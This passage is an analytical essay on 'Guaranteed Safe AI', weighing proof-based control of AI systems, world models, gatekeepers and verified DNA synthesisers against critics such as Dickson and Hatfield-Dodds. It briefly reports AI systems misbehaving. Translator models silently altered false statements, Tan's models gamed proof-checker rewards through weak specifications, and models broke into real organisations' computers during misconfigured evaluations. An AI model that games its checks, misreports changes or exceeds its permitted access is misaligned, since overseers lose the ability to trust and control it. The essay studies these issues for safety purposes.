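Even with a perfect proof (δ = 0), the second part of the limit on the risk remains. If the system takes one step a second and ε is one in a million, the limit is about 0.4 percent after an hour and 8 percent after a day. To stay below the aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours, the model could be wrong only about once in 114,000 years. The formula overstates the risk because it counts every error in the model as a violation, and many errors would do no harm. But nobody could establish such a small ε by testing, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave, so its value, like the probability of perfection, is a matter of somebody's belief.

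Engineers can reduce ε by making the model less specific. For example, the model can allow a range of pedestrian movements instead of predicting one, and the verifier then has to show that the car is safe for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for people, whom nobody can model both accurately and intelligibly. But a wider range makes more actions look dangerous. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could apply this to human psychology. If the model of a chatbot's user allows every possible reaction, almost any answer could lead to harm, and the verifier will reject nearly all of them.

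Dalrymple and colleagues also propose monitoring the system in use. A simpler backup takes over if observations contradict the world model, and approval can expire after a fixed time. One critic, in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, thought monitoring an excellent idea but pointless for anyone who believed in the guarantee. That objection fails because the guarantee holds only while the model is right, and monitoring is how one would notice an error in it. However, the warning may come too late if the first sign of an error is an accident.

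### Who would write the proofs

In 2023 the shortage of skilled labour looked like the most obvious obstacle. Tegmark and Omohundro thought AI would soon remove it, because finding a proof is a search problem and AI was already good at searching through moves in chess and Go. In 2020 a language model proved 56.5 percent of a set of theorems from the Metamath library, and two years later another system proved 82.6 percent. Tegmark and Omohundro also expected AI to shorten the search by splitting long proofs into shorter ones. If the number of candidates doubles with every symbol, a proof of 40 symbols has about a trillion candidates, while two proofs of 20 symbols together have about two million.

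Dalrymple and colleagues describe how one might train such a prover. One model translates mathematics from ordinary language into logic, and another tries to prove the results. When a translated statement is provable and as useful as the original, the translator learns from it as a correct example. The two models improve together. They would work only with a proof checker and never act in the outside world, which should make them safer to train than a general assistant.

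The forecast about labour has held up well, since Claude wrote the 239 proofs. A weakness of the training method is that it rewards translations that lead to provable statements. Cornish and colleagues suspect that this kind of reward taught specialised translators to correct false statements without flagging the change. Requiring each statement to be useful in later proofs may catch some of these mistakes, but a statement can be useful and still differ from what its author meant.

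### What Mars and water show

Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to make sure that bugs in the onboard software would not cause it to fail. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk. Eliminating the software risk would therefore lower the failure rate from 50 to about 40 percent. The historical rate is a poor guide to the risk of a modern mission, but it illustrates how much risk can remain even when the software is flawless.

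Dickson gives two reasons why engineers cannot simply extend the proof to the landing. They lack a complete set of formal rules for physics, chemistry and biology to use in such a proof. They would also need precise data on the initial conditions, such as the state of every relevant cell in a patient's body. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the second problem in a footnote, saying that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that do not follow from physics alone. They propose to infer these facts from observation and allow for uncertainty. Dickson objects that gathering such data is often the hardest and most expensive part of the work. Scientists who mapped about a millionth of a human brain in 2024 produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain at the same resolution would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

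Omohundro answered in the comments that engineers can design systems to be provably safe, which is also the usual reply to Rice's theorem. He also argued that physicists already have a theory that completely covers ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models and rules for safe design.

But knowing the fundamental laws is not enough to predict what happens. Nobody can work out from quantum field theory alone how water freezes under high pressure. Physicists use measurements to choose suitable approximations, so a proof that relies on an approximation is only as reliable as those measurements. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worried that a proof might no longer hold when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues can answer that a revision is unlikely to matter under ordinary conditions.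 Their answer to his other doubt, that a provably safe design might need far too much computing power, is weaker. They suggest building large models from smaller approximate ones, which again leaves open how accurate the approximations are.

Omohundro's reply works best for things people build. A designer can choose a simple pump or keep a chemical below its boiling point, but nobody designed the human immune system to be easy to verify. Other people's software presents a similar difficulty. One can prove, at least in a formal model, that a program resists every attack on itself. Proving that it never sends an innocent-looking series of requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database would require a model of that database, including the bug. Omohundro said his aim was to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, which is much more feasible than proving that an AI will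 never do harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the complaint that the world is too complicated to model. They argue that an AI would have to carry out complex plans reliably to threaten humanity, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible too. But verification is harder than attack, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover every plan the system might choose.

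They also compare their proposal with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory has since brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade. This is a good argument for mathematical models, but structural engineers use those models to estimate how much load a bridge can bear, not to prove that it will never collapse. They also learned much of what they know by studying bridges that collapsed.

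### Verified tools

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects to the larger claims made for formal verification, although he likes the method. He maintains Hypothesis, a Python testing library that about a million developers use. He thinks that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools, and that proofs that treat the computer's rounded numbers as exact are irrelevant to the real model.

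He is right about size, since the largest network in the 2026 competition results described earlier had 138 million parameters. But not all the proposals require proofs about a model's parameters. Tegmark and Omohundro would replace the network with ordinary code, and Dalrymple and colleagues allow a verifier to approve each output, much as a verified monitor does, even if no one understands the network.

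Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary code can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance, because they believe that neural networks get their power from how they learn, and that once a network has learned a task, other kinds of program can do it as efficiently. They concede that an AI may need to be an AGI before it can put all its own knowledge into code, which could be too late. Their alternative is to have a second AI write out the first one's methods using mechanistic interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a trained network to find out how it works. Most of the plan depends on this working for a whole language model, and no one yet knows whether it can.

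Hatfield-Dodds says that using a world model to check outputs merely moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time listing the dangers and asking why each would or would not occur. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety plan depends on assumptions, and that a world model at least states them openly, so regulators and the public can dispute them. The hidden assumption about pilots in the 737 MAX shows that this is a real advantage. But writing an assumption down does not make it more likely to be true, so Hatfield-Dodds's objection to the word "guaranteed" still stands.

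He supports using AI to write formally verified tools and other software, but not as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself, because people will also want systems that do things no verified tool can do. A safe tool can also easily become part of an unsafe agent if someone repeatedly asks it which action would be best and sends the answer to a robot.

### A DNA synthesiser that refuses harmful orders

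Both sides of the dispute discuss DNA synthesisers, machines that make strands of DNA from a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T. Biologists worry that someone could use one to make a dangerous virus. Tegmark and Omohundro want these machines to run only with a proof of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a narrower goal, synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

Suppose experts have drawn up a list of dangerous sequences. The narrow guarantee might say:

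*For every order s: if s contains 50 consecutive letters that also occur in a listed sequence, the machine does not make s.*

A proof can cover all of the roughly 10³⁰ possible sequences of 50 letters. Because the program only compares strings of letters, engineers can specify its task exactly. The specification must also require the machine to accept legitimate orders.

This is still a long way from a guarantee that the machine will do no harm:

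| Link in the argument | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The program refuses every order that matches the list. | An exact definition of a match and a proof about the code | Engineers can prove this with current methods. |
| The machine makes only what the program has approved. | A formal model of the electronics, pumps and valves, and protection against tampering | Engineers can prove part of it and have to inspect the rest. |
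| Every dangerous sequence matches the list. | A model of how DNA sequences affect people, animals and crops | Biologists have to judge this. |
| Nobody obtains the same sequence in another way. | A model of what customers do and of other machines | This is largely a guess. |

Suppose an assessor estimates the yearly chance that a harmful order gets through as 1 in 1,000 because of a software defect, 1 in 1,000 because of tampering, and 1 in 100 because the sequence is missing from the list. The total risk is then at most 1.2 percent. A perfect proof of the program lowers that limit to 1.1 percent, and reducing it further depends on how good the list is. The proof would still be worth having, because an attacker who wanted a well-known pathogen would have to find another source.

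Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a more ambitious system that would verify, for each sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a chosen limit. It would replace the list with a world model that relates molecules to disease. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dickson points out that in 2022 one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and some infections last for years.

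Other participants in the discussion thought this unfair, because one can recognise many dangerous sequences without simulating a whole body. That is true of the narrow guarantee, but Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that an AI for designing molecules should produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans", which requires knowing what a new molecule does in the body.

A very good but imperfect world model would leave a noticeable risk. If it misjudged one order in a million, and customers placed 100,000 orders a year, there would be about a 10 percent chance of at least one mistake each year. Most mistakes would involve harmless orders from honest customers. But an attacker would look for orders the model gets wrong, so the error rate on ordinary orders would be a poor measure of the danger. The bound then becomes a guess, because nobody knows how well the model would withstand a determined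 search.

Dickson adds that a customer or inspector who receives a valid proof still has to find out whether it describes the actual machine, because someone may have changed a chip or added a hidden connection. Dalrymple and colleagues say that proof certificates let parties check safety with very little trust in one another, but this is true only of checking the mathematics.

### ARIA's change of course

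The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British research agency ARIA. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and ends in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. Dalrymple hoped this would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies each output before anyone acts on it.

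In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained why the agency had cancelled an £18 million project to train specialised AI for the work. General-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive without ARIA's help. ARIA redirected the money to tools that such models could use. He also said a proof checker gives an AI feedback that is much harder to cheat than a set of tests. Tan's models still cheated this kind of feedback by exploiting weak specifications.

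ARIA later abandoned a planned round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme's website, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it made the change because it now rejects the programme's earlier assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Nora Ammann became director, and Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

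In a more recent version of *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA invites teams to build software components for real use, with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each result. This is a better test than a proof alone, since the attackers can look for mistakes in the specification and the assumptions. ARIA had not yet announced the winners of an earlier call, so the new approach has no results yet. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a verified firewall to protect internet connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Such a firewall would be valuable, but it is software that people can specify, so success would show little about whether anyone can guarantee the behaviour of an AGI.

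### What cheaper proofs change

Proofs now take less work to produce, which strengthens the labour part of the case. Dickson himself accepted that AI would probably help prove theorems. It is now more realistic to demand a proof for a compression library or a firewall. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* thought most of the plan was too immature to be useful soon but made an exception for software security, which seems reasonable.

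Making proofs easier to produce does not improve the list of dangerous DNA sequences, predict how a patient's cells will behave, define harmful advice, or make a brain scan more accurate. Ammann expects trust to become concentrated in the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and she wants better ways for people to examine them. She also sees an open problem in how an outsider can know that a proof applies to the system in question, which was one of Dickson's objections.

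Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two versions give different results. For the synthesiser, it might find a harmless vaccine ingredient that one rule allows and another forbids. This would make disagreements easier to notice, but biologists would still have to decide which rule is right.

Proofs about code also do not cover how people configure a system or how the trained model behaves. Both caused a malfunction that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which its models broke into real organisations' computers during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. A verified barrier around a test can prevent this kind of accident only if the proof also covers the settings that staff actually use.

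The same progress that made proofs easier to produce has weakened the case in another respect. Tegmark and Omohundro knew that people could copy and alter open models, so they wanted every sufficiently powerful chip to run only code with a valid proof. Easier proofs would help willing developers comply, but governments and chip makers around the world would also have to adopt the rule. Until they do, anyone can run an openly available model on existing chips.
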